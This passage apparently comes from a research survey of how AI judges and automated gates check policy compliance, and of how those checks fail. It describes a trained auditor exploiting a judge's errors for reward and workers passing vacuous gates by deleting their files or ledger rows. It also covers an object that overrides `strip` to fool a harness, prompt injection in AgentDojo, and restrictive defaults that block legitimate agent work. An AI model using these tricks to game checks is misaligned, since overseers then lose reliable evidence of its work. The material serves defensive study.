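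If the errors reviewed by hand were typical, combining these shares with GPT-5's overall error rates suggests that matching to the wrong guideline caused missed violations on roughly 10% to 15% of violating turns and errors on about 4% to 5% of compliant ones. The real difference between how often GPT-5 picks the wrong guideline on violating and compliant turns could be larger, because a violating turn flagged under the wrong guideline counts as a success.

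The absolute rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. The researchers searched for violations that another model judge had failed to detect, so the test cases were unusually hard. Results also varied between models, from GPT-4o, which caught 51% to 57% of violations, to Gemini 3 Pro, which caught 91% to 95%. Even Gemini 3 Pro got both the guideline and the verdict right on every turn in only about half of the conversations.

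Before training on this task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, caught 26% to 32% of violations. After training on 1,400 examples from the airline conversations, it caught 87% to 89%, and it did about as well in healthcare and insurance as it did with airlines.

### Exceptions and conditional rules

An exception narrows a rule's applicability condition, so an overseer that misreads the exception will also misjudge when the rule applies. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The easiest policies contain rules that the conversation gives enough evidence to judge, along with distractor rules on the same topic that nothing in the conversation triggers. The next level adds exceptions, which can waive other rules, and conditional rules, which can make them stricter. The hardest policies express the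 same kinds of rule in invented terminology. In the main test, a model must list exactly the rules that the chatbot violated.

GPT-5.5 gave the exact list in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. A single mistake makes the whole list wrong, and the policies get longer at each level, averaging 16, 29 and 33 rules. If mistakes on different rules were independent, the first two scores would both correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule, and the third to about 94%. Longer policies could therefore explain much of the drop from the first level to the second.

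At the first level, distractors caused few errors. For most models, most mistakes, often more than 90%, involved rules relevant to the conversation. Models are evidently good at dismissing plainly irrelevant rules, but they do worse when they match a keyword without checking who said it or whether the speaker was denying it.

At the second level, exceptions became the main source of error for most models. A common error was to apply an exception because a phrase suggested it, even though the context ruled it out, which could excuse a rule the chatbot had broken. Conditional rules caused more errors at the third level, where GPT-5.5 listed some of them as violated instead of using them to decide whether other rules had been violated. It had handled the same structure correctly in ordinary language.

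Zhang and colleagues also had models judge one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already assembled. At the second level, GPT-5.5's rate of exact matches rose from 35.3% to 51.5%. The rate rose from 2.0% to 42.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, an open OpenAI model that classifies text under a policy the user supplies. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from having to find the exceptions that affect a rule. At the first level, where there were no exceptions to find, GPT-5.5's rate fell slightly, from 54.0% to 47.8%.

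Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied exceptions that have exceptions of their own. One of their tests uses a fictional law on spacecraft crews:

- Crew members need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt.
- That exemption doesn't cover orbital missions.
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

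A 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence is exempt from the first rule. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 gave the right answer each time. Opus 4.6 answered 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly. All seven errors were wrongful rejections, and when the researchers ran each of those cases ten more times, it got none right.

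In these cases, the model overlooked an exemption and so imposed a requirement that didn't apply. This is the reverse of the common failure in *SafePyramid*, where models saw exceptions that weren't there. Correcting one error can make the other worse. When Simpson and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model to consider each exemption independently, wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but 20 wrongful approvals appeared and accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

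Most of the original failures soon disappeared. By April, Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right with the same model name and prompt, and the newer Opus 4.7 got all 68. GPT-5.4 missed two of 58 insurance cases in March, but none in April on a larger set that included them. Simpson and colleagues withdrew an earlier finding about GPT-5.4's reasoning effort after failing to reproduce it. Developers have since released stronger models, so these error rates are a poor guide to current performance.

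The researchers then wrote 20 harder insurance cases, and the four model configurations they tested each got between 18 and 20 right. Three of the four failed the same case. They approved a claim for a large project that qualified for enhanced cover, even though an earlier condition had already blocked the claim.

The company behind the study sells a rule engine that competes with language models at this task. The engine scored 100% throughout, but the benchmark's correct answers came from the same formal rules that the engine executes. The score therefore doesn't show that the engine would interpret a real law correctly.

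### Checking real loan applications

In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on real documents at Erste Bank in Austria. The model turned the bank's corporate lending policy into 36 rules and checked 11 loan applications against each, making 396 checks. It marked 290 as compliant, 41 as policy exceptions (deviations that the bank may permit but must document), 38 as non-compliant and 25 as missing information, and sent the other two for manual review.

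The model sometimes judged conditions well. One rule requires a long environmental and social questionnaire for companies above a turnover threshold and a shorter form for those below it. The model correctly identified a company as below the threshold and detected that the shorter form was missing.

Bank staff already knew of 13 policy exceptions in the 11 applications, and the model reported 11 of them. In one of the two misses, it identified that the exception applied but marked the rule as met because the application already mentioned the exception. In the other, the application listed conditions attached to an earlier loan. The model could not determine whether they also covered the new loan, so it failed to report that the new loan had no conditions.

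With only 13 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 58% to 96%. The 13 are also only the exceptions people had already found. The model flagged others that staff had overlooked, so the total is unknown.

Voboril concludes that the system tends to flag too much rather than too little. That may be right, but false alarms are much easier to notice than missed rules. A false alarm goes to a reviewer, whereas a rule that the model wrongly considers irrelevant is counted among the 290 compliant verdicts, which include inapplicable rules. An expert examined only selected findings, and a full count of correct and incorrect verdicts would have taken too much work. The 290 verdicts could therefore include more missed rules than the two already known.

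### When several rules apply at once

An overseer can also check one applicable rule correctly but stop before checking another that applies. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) shows this happening in an answer key. The researchers had an AI system build the key for 60 cases, and its outcomes differed from human readers' conclusions in 18. In the disagreements the researchers inspected, the readers had relied on a second clause that the key's rule for that case didn't evaluate. In one, the key listed an application as approved because it passed a rule on transformer capacity, but the readers rejected it under an eligibility clause in a later regulation.

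In another 36 cases, the key and the readers agreed on the outcome but not on which clauses decided it. That leaves only six cases with full agreement.

This matters for the other studies too, because many of their answer keys also come from models. The labels in *SafePyramid* came from a majority vote of three models, although experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they reviewed. If an answer key omits an applicable rule, a judge that misses the same rule is scored as correct, while a judge that identifies it is scored as raising a false alarm. Measured error rates can therefore be too high or too low.

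Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Policy*, examined 1,000 labelled cases from chatbots in use and found that 47.6% involved more than one of the organisation's policies. For example, a user might ask for product information and personal health advice in one message, when policy permits the first and forbids the second. The chatbots were about three times as likely to make errors in such cases.

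In a controlled comparison, five models mishandled 2% to 4% of requests that involved a single policy. When they had to satisfy the same requirements together in one response, they failed on 16% to 49%.

Chatbots made these errors, but an overseer has to work out how the same rules combine. Liu and colleagues fixed in advance what each response had to include and avoid, so the judge did not have to work this out. Otherwise, they could not have separated the judge's mistakes from the chatbot's.

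### Applying a rule too widely

The clearest evidence that judges can err towards over-application comes from Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*. They trained a small model to act as an auditor, which posed as a customer and tried to make a flight-booking agent break its rules. The agent had 20 rules. Programs checked 16 of them, and during training a language model helped to judge the other four:

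- Mention premium options when they are available.
- Suggest a return flight when the user asks for a one-way trip but might plausibly need one.
- Get explicit confirmation before making or changing a booking.
- Never reveal internal pricing information.

Two authors labelled 208 instances by hand and disagreed on only one. Of the remaining 207, the judge flagged 77% as violations, compared with 20% for the human labellers. The judge caught 38 of the 42 real violations but also flagged 121 instances that were not violations, so only 24% of its flags were correct.

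None of the judge's flags for the confirmation rule were correct. The agent mostly searched for flights and almost never booked or changed anything, so the rule seldom applied, but the judge still flagged the agent for acting without confirmation. The rules on premium options and return flights are also conditional, and a judge that ignores the condition will treat every omission as a violation. The published figures don't show how many false alarms arose this way.

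Mishra and colleagues then checked whether the auditor had learned to exploit these errors during training, since its reward depended partly on the judge. They compared several training methods, including GRPO, which reinforces attempts that score above their group's average. During GRPO training, the judge's flags under the confirmation rule rose from 133 to 302, but a program that looked for bookings or changes made without prior confirmation found none. The auditor had apparently learned to steer conversations toward exchanges that the judge wrongly flagged as violations. DPO, which learns only from the best and worst attempts in each group, showed no such rise.

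The auditor exploited over-application because it was rewarded for finding violations. An agent rewarded for complying would instead benefit from a judge that wrongly found rules inapplicable.

The exploitation inflated the number of violations much more than it changed the study's main result. When the researchers scored all 20 rules with programs, the best auditors exposed violations of 11 rules instead of 12, and the ranking of the methods stayed the same. However, the programs may miss violations that depend on the meaning of what the agent said.

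## Checks that pass because there was nothing to check

A check can also pass wrongly when nobody has misjudged a rule. If the log for the dose rule fails to load, the overseer has no conversations in which to misread a question or overlook a bad answer, but the check can still pass.

### The empty-state definition

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, define this fault for *harnesses*, the software that runs an AI agent and decides when its task is finished. In their design, the agent, or *worker*, edits files, and a gate that the worker can't alter inspects the result. If the gate passes the files, the harness marks the task as done, whether or not the worker claims to have finished. Otherwise, the worker tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

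Let P be the condition that the gate tests, and let ∅ be the state in which the worker's files are missing or empty. The gate is *vacuous* if P(∅) is true. (Formal verification has an older meaning of the word, which concerns parts of a formula rather than missing files.) It follows that a worker can get past any vacuous gate by deleting its files:

1. The files belong to the worker, so deleting them breaks no access rule.
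2. After the deletion, the state is ∅.
3. P(∅) is true, so the gate passes.
4. The harness marks the task as done on the first attempt. Its log contains a real pass from the real gate, so nothing downstream can distinguish this from a genuine success.

Bhardwaj and colleagues add that such a worker satisfies no part of the task's purpose. This assumes that the purpose requires something to exist. If a gate checks only that a file contains no passwords, deleting the file meets the requirement, even though the gate is still vacuous under the definition. The definition therefore works best as a screening test. If a gate passes when there is nothing to check, its designer should ask whether an empty result would have been acceptable.

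The same test is useful for benchmarks. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that returned only empty responses on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It passed 38% of them, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an empty response to these as a success. Leaving the ticket unchanged is the right outcome, but the pass gave no evidence that the agent had looked up the ticket or knew the rule. Some later benchmarks report this baseline. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a do-nothing agent passed none of the 397 validation tasks.

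### An empty ledger and an unseen citation

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the definition to their own catalogue of 69 ready-made tasks. One task asks the worker to repair a ledger whose transactions don't reconcile. The gate checked that total debits equalled total credits and that every transaction had a category. In an empty ledger, both totals are 0 and no transaction lacks a category, so the easiest way to pass was to delete every transaction. The prompt told the worker not to delete rows, but the gate didn't check for deletions. An instruction in the prompt can't replace that check, because the gate is there in case the worker doesn't follow instructions.

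*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) reports a similar failure in a program that recomputes published figures from evidence files. When an auditor replaced the evidence with an empty value, the program found no mismatch.

A second task in the catalogue was meant to catch invented legal citations. A citation names a *reporter*, which is a published series of court decisions, between a volume number and a page number. The gate worked in four steps:

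1. Read a reference file of known reporters.
2. Build a search pattern from the abbreviations in that file.
3. Search the document for text that matches the pattern.
4. Check each match against the reference file.

The gate passed a document citing an invented case, *Smith v. Jones*, 500 F.3d 100. The reference file didn't list "F.3d", so the pattern didn't match the citation and the search found nothing to check. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a fabricated citation is more likely than a genuine one to name a reporter missing from the file, so the gate was especially likely to miss the citations it was meant to catch.

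In the ledger task, the check has nothing to examine because the worker deletes rows. In the citation task, the document is full of text, but the gate misses citations to reporters that aren't on its list. Requiring the document to exist would therefore change nothing, and requiring at least one match would help only a little. A brief with nine citations to listed reporters and one invented citation to an unlisted reporter would produce nine matches and pass. The gate needs to find citations without relying on the list it checks them against, for instance by looking for any abbreviation between two numbers.

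### Why reviewers miss the fault

A reviewer who read the ledger gate line by line would find nothing to correct, because debits should equal credits and transactions should have categories. The problem is the word "every", because an empty ledger satisfies any rule about every transaction. In the citation gate, the search and the lookup each work as written, but the gate fails because they share a list. According to its documentation, the gate would flag any citation that was not a real case. The code could not do this, but a reader would have had to compare the code and documentation closely to notice.

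Software tests have the same weakness, in two forms. In the first, the test loops over a collection and checks each item, so if the collection is empty, no check runs and the test passes. In the second, the test gathers the faulty items into a list and checks that the list is empty. This test also passes when there were no items to examine, although it looks safer because its final check always runs.

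Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote a scanner for such tests, but it initially detected only the first form. They discovered this when it missed a test of the second form. One of them had written that test earlier the same day, after spending hours fixing the same fault elsewhere, so knowing about the problem evidently gives little protection against it.

### How many checks have the fault

Bhardwaj and colleagues say that they found 47 vacuous gates in their catalogue, all in code that had shipped and passed review. They found them mainly by damaging finished work on purpose, for example by emptying a file, and seeing whether the gate noticed. However, the 47 are regression cases, and they cover several faults:

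| What the case records | Cases |
|---|---|
| The gate accepted defective work | 20 |
| The gate still accepted defective work after a partial repair | 14 |
| The gate reported that it could not run when it should have rejected the work | 11 |
| The gate rejected sound work | 2 |

The last 13 cases aren't passes, so they can't be vacuous passes. The 14 partial repairs may involve gates already counted among the 20. At most 34 gates therefore passed with nothing to check, and the number could be much lower. That is still a lot for a catalogue of 69 tasks.

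The measuring tool had similar problems. At first it could run only one kind of gate and silently skipped the others, so it missed 23 of the 57 tasks it should have covered. After the researchers fixed this, 84 of 233 altered files got the verdict "could not run", mostly because gates returned it for empty or malformed files. The tool excluded these files from its calculations, so the false-accept rate looked perfect even though more than a third of the evidence was missing.

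The researchers also scanned the 2,811 test functions for their own engine and found that 14 (about 0.5%) could pass on an empty collection. Three of these were security tests. One checked that no tool accepts a file path, and it still passed after the researchers disabled the code that registers tools, because there were no tools left to check.

These figures come from a self-audit. The same project produced the tasks, the gates and the deliberate damage, so a problem that none of its members thought of would be missing from all three. The members also chose the catalogue and haven't tested anyone else's harness. The 47 cases show that the fault can be common in reviewed code, but they don't give a rate for other systems.

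Better evidence that the problem is widespread comes from older research on *rotten green tests*, which pass although some or all of their checks never run. *Rotten Green Tests* flagged 294 of 19,905 tests, about 1.5%, in mature projects written in the language Pharo. *RTj* (2019) found 427 in Java projects, including one whose only check sat in a loop over a list that was always empty. *Rotten green tests in Java, Pharo and Python* (Aranega, Delplanque and colleagues, 2021) examined about a hundred mature projects in each language and found such tests in all three. In Pharo and Python, the tests had hidden real bugs. These counts partly overstate the problem, because empty collections are only one cause of rotten green tests. But a search for checks that never run would miss tests that gather faults into a list, because their final check does run.

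### Requiring something to exist

The usual fix is an *existence obligation*, which requires the gate to confirm that there is something to check before it applies the test. If the designer knows how much there should be, the gate can also require a minimum amount, called a *floor*.

Suppose the ledger has four rows, with a debit and a credit of 100 that match and a debit of 60 against a credit of 50. A worker could delete the last two rows and leave a balanced ledger that isn't empty. Requiring at least four rows would catch this, but the worker could then replace the deleted rows with two invented ones that balance. The repaired gate in the catalogue is stricter because it keeps a list of the original transaction identifiers and requires all of them to be present. That requirement alone would not stop a worker from keeping every row and setting every amount to zero. Existence obligations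 handle missing files better than files that keep their structure but lose their content, and in a later experiment some of the repaired gates still accepted files of the second kind.

A required minimum can also be too high. If one of the four rows is an accidental duplicate, the right fix is to delete it, but a check that requires all four will reject the correct result.

For the dose rule, a floor on the number of conversations loaded is safer than a floor of one dose question per log, since it catches logs that failed to load without rejecting good logs that happen to contain no dose questions. If one conversation in 200 contains a dose question, and conversations are independent, a log of 200 conversations contains none with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. Requiring one would reject more than a third of good logs of that size. For logs of 1,000 conversations, the figure falls to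 about 0.7%.

Designers may overlook the ways a check can block good work. Before Bhardwaj and colleagues built their measuring tool, they found six faulty gates by hand and compared each with its documentation. The documentation mentioned three of the four faults that let bad work through, but neither of the two that blocked good work. Six cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the researchers offer a plausible explanation. People who write a check think about what it might fail to catch, and they usually haven't thought of the legitimate inputs it wrongly rejects.

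For access-control rules, the minimum number of requests a clause must cover can be as low as one. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, which found 12 clauses that covered no requests, now requires every clause to cover at least one. The check needs no extra pass because the program already goes through all the requests to test for soundness. A clause that covers nothing today could still matter later, for instance once somebody registers a private receiver, so a failure is a reason to review the clause rather than delete it automatically.

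### A release gate that skipped its checks

Jeon describes a release gate that passed even though some of its test cases never ran. The gate was meant to run a set of cases before each release of a system that looks for specified conditions in stored sensor readings. Because a database wasn't ready, both false-alarm cases and two of the eight consistency cases didn't run, and the gate passed in 48 seconds. The short run time was the only outward sign of trouble, and most people would take it as good news.

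No case had returned a result, and the build passed because of two decision rules. The first looked for violations only among cases with results, so it found none. The second combined the results into a single value and failed the build only if that value was false. With no results to combine, the value was a marker meaning "no answer", which did not count as false.

Several reasonable decisions combined to cause this. The pipeline waited for one database to be ready but not for the other. When the data-loading step hit an error, it logged a warning and continued. The software then correctly marked each affected case as unavailable, and both rules considered only the remaining cases. By then the evidence of the problem was gone, and nothing compared the number of cases that had run with the number that should have.

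The repair, after about two weeks of passing builds, had four parts:

- A third verdict, "unable to determine", now fails the build.
- The gate works out how many cases to expect from the case definitions, so adding a case raises the expected number automatically.
- The second rule now fails the build unless the combined value is true.
- Each section of the report prints how many cases ran beside how many should have.

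The stricter mode switches on automatically for release builds but not on developers' own machines, where a missing database is normal.

The next build failed on the same six cases out of eight that had been passing. It passed again only after the team fixed the missing data and the counts were eight of eight and seven of seven. Six of the eleven tests written for the new decision rule failed against the old code because it treated an empty set of results as a pass. Jeon recommends giving every gate a test input in which nothing runs, since an input in which everything succeeds can't reveal this fault.

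The repair shows whether cases ran, but not whether the detectors they test still work. Separate work on the same system found a detector that triggered by only 0.000177 percentage points. If it had stopped triggering, its case would still have run and the repaired gate would have passed.

The case comes from a single author, Jeon, who has anonymised the system, so outsiders can't inspect it. Jeon also admits to making the same mistake while writing the paper. A program meant to keep identifying details out of the published files reported success even though it had skipped every file.

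### Checks whose answer comes from the subject

Jeon's expected count works because it comes from the case definitions. If the gate had taken that count from the cases that ran, both numbers would have come from the run being checked, and the gate would have compared six with six and passed.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call this fault *self-attestation*. A check reads some value f(s) from its subject s and applies a test Q to that value. The check is self-attested if the subject can choose f(s) whether or not it has the property the check is meant to detect. A subject without the property can then pass by supplying any value that Q accepts.

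The harness required a written reason for every passing verdict. It checked that the reason wasn't blank by calling the text's own `strip` method, which normally removes surrounding spaces, and seeing whether anything was left. But a Python object can redefine this method, and the harness accepted an empty reason from a gate when the reason's `strip` method returned "looks-fine". An existence obligation would not help, because the object exists and its `strip` method returns text. The harness should instead call Python's built-in version of the method, which the object cannot change.

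A test of the project's installer had a related fault. It used a stand-in for Python that accepted every installation, although many real systems refuse the kind the installer attempted. After the researchers rewrote the test to check where the installer put its files, the old installer failed five of the seven cases. Two commercial AI agents found these faults and a similar third one while auditing code they had not written. The researchers reproduced each fault by hand, but they don't claim a rate because they don't know what the agents missed.

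Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, measured how much such a check can miss, using an air traffic control simulator. One test checks that the width of a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped loop an aircraft flies while it waits, is within 6% of twice the aircraft's turning radius. When a deliberate error changed the speed from 230 to 200 knots, the radius shrank by 24%, because it varies with the square of the speed. The test still passed because it calculated the expected width from the same wrong speed. Running it on more flights would not have caught the error, since the measured and expected widths changed together. When Canedo took the expected speed from published procedures instead, the test suite caught 8 more of 46 deliberate errors.

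Whether a rule applies can also depend on what users say about themselves, as when a user avoids the dose rule by claiming to be a nurse. The company could check the account against a professional register instead of relying on the user's word.

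## Situations that no rule covers

If the company has only the dose rule, even a perfect overseer would pass the chatbot's wrong answer about taking two medicines together. Whether that answer counts as allowed depends on how the rulebook treats everything its rules don't mention, which many rulebooks don't state.

### Normative gaps and closure rules

The legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin analysed this problem in *Normative Systems* (1971). Their method is to pick the features that matter for a decision, list every combination of them, and check which combinations the rules settle. A combination the rules leave unsettled is a *normative gap*.

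Suppose the company cares about whether a question asks about a dose and whether it asks about combining medicines. The dose rule then gives these results.

| Asks about a dose | Asks about combining medicines | Answering without advising a clinician |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | Forbidden |
| yes | no | Forbidden |
| no | yes | No rule |
| no | no | No rule |

No rule covers two of the four combinations. This does no harm in the last one, which includes the pancake recipe, but it does in the third. With n such features there are 2ⁿ combinations, so twenty features give more than a million, too many to review by hand.

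Alchourrón and Bulygin distinguish these gaps from cases where the rules are complete but someone lacks a fact or can't tell whether a vague term applies.

Alchourrón and Bulygin distinguish two meanings of "permitted". An action is *weakly* permitted if no rule forbids it, and *strongly* permitted if some rule allows it. They use this distinction to answer the argument that gaps don't exist because whatever no rule forbids is permitted. If "permitted" means weakly permitted, that premise is true by definition and doesn't show whether gaps exist, and if it means strongly permitted, the premise is false of any system with gaps.

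The difference matters when rules change. If the company has never considered questions about drug combinations, a new rule against answering them fills a gap. If its policy already explicitly allows the chatbot to answer them, the new rule contradicts the old one, and somebody has to decide which prevails.

A *closure rule* decides every case that no other rule covers. A permissive closure rule allows whatever no other rule forbids, as criminal law does under the principle that there is no crime without a law. A restrictive one forbids whatever no other rule allows, as with a public body that has only the powers a statute gives it. Either kind can decide a case badly. If the company adds a permissive closure rule to the dose rule, it officially allows the wrong answer about the two medicines. If it adds a restrictive one, the chatbot can't give out pancake recipes until someone writes a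 rule that allows them.

### How access-control systems handle silence

Software that guards files can't leave the question open, because it must either open the file or refuse. OASIS, a standards body, publishes XACML, a widely known language for writing access policies. XACML divides the work between a *decision point*, which evaluates the policy, and an *enforcement point*, which grants or refuses access. The decision point returns one of four results:

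- **Permit** or **Deny**, if the policy settles the request.
- **NotApplicable**, if no policy matches the request.
- **Indeterminate**, if the decision point can't reach a decision, for example because of an error.

Suppose a company's policy has one rule that allows its AI agent to read product manuals and another that forbids it to read payroll records. The agent asks to read the customer list. Neither rule matches, so both return NotApplicable, and a *combining algorithm* has to merge the two results into one.

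The *deny-overrides* algorithm returns Deny if any rule returns Deny. Here no rule returns Deny, Permit or an error, so the result is NotApplicable. *Deny-unless-permit* returns Permit if any rule returns Permit and Deny otherwise, so here the result is Deny. *Permit-unless-deny* returns Deny if any rule returns Deny and Permit otherwise, so here the result is Permit.

A *deny-biased* enforcement point then grants access only if it receives Permit, while a *permit-biased* one refuses access only if it receives Deny.

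| Combining algorithm | Decision | Permit-biased enforcement | Deny-biased enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | NotApplicable | The agent reads the list | Access refused |
| Deny-unless-permit | Deny | Access refused | Access refused |
| Permit-unless-deny | Permit | The agent reads the list | The agent reads the list |

The name "deny-overrides" sounds strict, but the algorithm only ranks the rules that applied, and it leaves silence for the enforcement point to deal with. A deny-biased enforcement point, for its part, gives no protection if the policy has already turned silence into Permit. An auditor who read only the policy, or only the enforcement settings, could therefore get the wrong idea of what the system allows. (XACML also defines a basic enforcement point whose response to NotApplicable is simply undefined.)

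OASIS recommends turning NotApplicable into Deny in most settings. Many web servers treat it as Permit, which the standard's security notes describe as risky because the same web address can take several forms, for instance with some characters replaced by "%" codes. If a rule recognises only one form, a request in another form doesn't match, and the server grants access. (The notes also state that an enforcement point must always refuse access without an explicit Permit, which contradicts the standard's own definition of a permit-biased enforcement point.) The problem is worse for rules about conversation, because nobody can list all the ways to ask about a dose, as programmers can with the equivalent forms of an address.

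Missing facts cause similar trouble. By default, XACML treats a missing attribute as an empty collection, so a condition that looks for a value there doesn't match. In one of the standard's examples, a policy grants access unless the person is a credit risk, so a person who should be refused may get in if the credit record is unavailable. Policy writers can instead mark an attribute as compulsory, so that its absence produces Indeterminate. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that generalises XACML beyond its original file format, keeps the four results and these ways of combining them.

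### What refusing by default costs an assistant

Refusing by default suits a file server, where an administrator can list the files and add a permission when somebody complains. It suits a general assistant less well, because the assistant gets requests that nobody listed, and most of them are harmless.

Suppose a share p of uncovered requests is harmful. Allowing a harmless one brings a benefit B, allowing a harmful one costs H, and refusing brings nothing. If the system can't tell the two apart, allowing is better on average when

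(1 − p) × B > p × H.

If one in a thousand requests that no rule covers is harmful, refusing all of them makes sense only if the harm from allowing that one is more than 999 times the benefit of allowing a harmless one. Few questions about recipes reach that ratio, but a request for permission to delete a customer database might. An agent can also ask a person before it acts, which prevents most of the harm and keeps most of the benefit but causes a delay.

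Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured the drawbacks of a restrictive default. Their software uses a language model to turn a written policy into rules. A gate then checks each of the agent's *tool calls* (requests to use other software) against those rules without using a model. One of their tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker has planted instructions in some of the material the agent reads.

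In the benchmark's simulated Slack workspace, the compiled rules mostly confined the agent to people, channels and web addresses that the user had named. The attack success rate fell from 70.5% to zero, but the agent's task success rate in runs without attacks also fell, from 90.5% to 14.3%. A typical task is to summarise an article that a colleague posted and send the summary to the team. The user hasn't given the article's address, so the gate blocks it, as it would block an address that an attacker had planted.

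The loss was 22.5 percentage points in the office-work tests, 8.3 in banking and 5.0 in travel, though the last two could be due to chance. Yu and colleagues attribute the differences to how often legitimate work involves targets that the agent discovers by reading. People making a payment usually name the payee or have paid them before. Refusing by default is therefore workable where somebody can say in advance what the agent will need, which is rarely possible for a general assistant.

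### Policy clauses that never become checks

A company with a complete written policy can still leave gaps when it turns the policy into automatic checks. Yu and colleagues tested their gate on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark with written policies for an airline and a shop. Among tool calls that changed data, the share that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. However, the compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline's policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's. Some of the other sections may contain nothing that a check on tool calls could enforce, but some enforceable clauses were left out.

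Of the 40 violations left in the shop tests, 21 broke one of two clauses that the compiler had missed, one on where refunds may go and the other on exchanging an item for itself. Another 5 broke a requirement to look up the order first, which was also missing. The remaining 14 involved the rule that users must confirm changes, mostly because the compiled version didn't guard the tool that changes a customer's address. The researchers attribute all but one of the 40 to gaps in the compiled rules. The gate's log would not have revealed these gaps, because it records only the calls that the gate refused.

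The same gap affected the measurement. When a clause is missing from both the gate and the rules used to count violations, violations of it are neither blocked nor counted. The researchers counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, and the first version of that set didn't properly cover refund destinations or same-item exchanges either. With that version, the gate's measured violation rate in the shop was 3.3%. After an audit found the omission, the researchers added two rules and the rate rose to 6.9%, although the agent's behaviour hadn't changed.

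A rule can also cover an action but be written so that it can never apply to it. In some of the compiled rule sets for AgentDojo, a ban on unknown recipients read a field named `recipient`. Some email tools call that field `recipients`, and the Slack tools for adding people to channels have no such field at all. The ban took effect only if the field held an unknown recipient, so it never blocked anything on these tools. In the Slack tests under one such rule set, all 15 successful attacks used a tool call that one of these rules failed to block.

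To repair this, a simple automatic check compared the fields each rule reads with the fields each tool has. Where they didn't match, the compiler substituted a broader rule. Successful Slack attacks then fell to zero, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%. Much of the restrictive default's harm to legitimate tasks had been hidden because the rule wasn't working.

The form of a rule also affects what happens when facts are missing. If the system has no information about the recipient, "block the payment if the recipient is unknown" lets the payment through, whereas "block the payment until the recipient is known" stops it. The compiler generally uses the second form for clauses about confirmation and authorisation, so missing facts lead to a refusal under those clauses.

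### Gaps in agent safety tests

Yu and colleagues could compare their rules with a written policy. For an agent with many tools, there is often no complete list of what could go wrong, so researchers have to search for uncovered situations. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, did this for three safety benchmarks, in four simulated environments each:

1. A language model wrote a short rule for each benchmark case, specific enough to prevent the unsafe behaviour in it. The researchers then reduced these to a compact set.
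2. A model generated 500 new tasks for each environment, using the same tools.
3. The researchers added the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. After each addition, they removed the tasks that the agent now handled safely, according to a judge model.
4. The *uncovered rate* was the share of the 500 tasks that were still unsafe after the last rule.

In one such task, the user asked the agent to reply to an invoice and use the payment link in the same email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from another email that had been forwarded and may have been malicious. None of the rules drawn from the benchmark prevented this.

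With three older, cheaper models as the agent, the uncovered rate ranged from 5.6% to 78.0% across the twelve environments. Chen and colleagues also tested five stronger models in five environments. GPT-5 did best, with rates of 6.6% to 13.4%, and Qwen3-32B did worst, with rates of 27.8% to 46.4%.

These figures depend on the agent's behavior as well as on gaps in the rules. The rules were only instructions in a prompt, so if a rule clearly applied and the agent ignored it, the task still counted as uncovered. A careful agent may also behave safely without any rule. This helps explain why the rate in the health environment was 13.4% for GPT-5 but 39.8% for Qwen3-32B.

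The researchers also used a model to check whether the remaining unsafe cases showed patterns absent from the original benchmark, and in most environments more than half did. The others resembled cases already in the benchmark, so a relevant rule may well have existed but been too narrow, or the agent may have disregarded it. Telling these explanations apart would require a record of which rules applied to each task. The judge's reported accuracy is 91.5%, so a rate as low as 5.6% could consist largely of judging errors.

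The results are still good evidence that passing a benchmark leaves many unsafe situations untested. The uncovered rate rose as the researchers generated more tasks, then levelled off, but they don't claim to have found every unsafe situation, because the number of possible situations is unlimited.

### Gaps in models' stated rules

Even a well-trained model may have no rule of its own for a situation that the written rules miss. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, prompted four models to describe their safety policies for 45 categories of harm, then tested whether their behavior matched the descriptions. OpenAI's o4-mini produced no clear rule for 13 of the categories (29%), while the other three models produced one for every category.

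However, a model can behave consistently without being able to state its rule. In the same tests, o4-mini refused 94% of plainly harmful requests in their original wording, the highest rate of the four models. It also had the highest consistency score, 0.80, against 0.545 for GPT-4.1. But Mittal left the 13 unclear categories out of o4-mini's average, so the two scores cover different numbers of categories. Counting those 13 as zero would lower o4-mini's score to 0.80 × 32/45, or about 0.57, and nearly erase its lead, though zero would be too harsh because a model can't break a rule it never stated.

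The four models gave the same type of rule, such as outright refusal or refusal with exceptions, in only 5 of the 45 categories. One of the four, DeepSeek-V3.1, also sorted the rules into types, so the exact count is somewhat uncertain. Even so, developers shouldn't assume that different models will fill a gap in the rules the same way.

### Stress tests of a published specification

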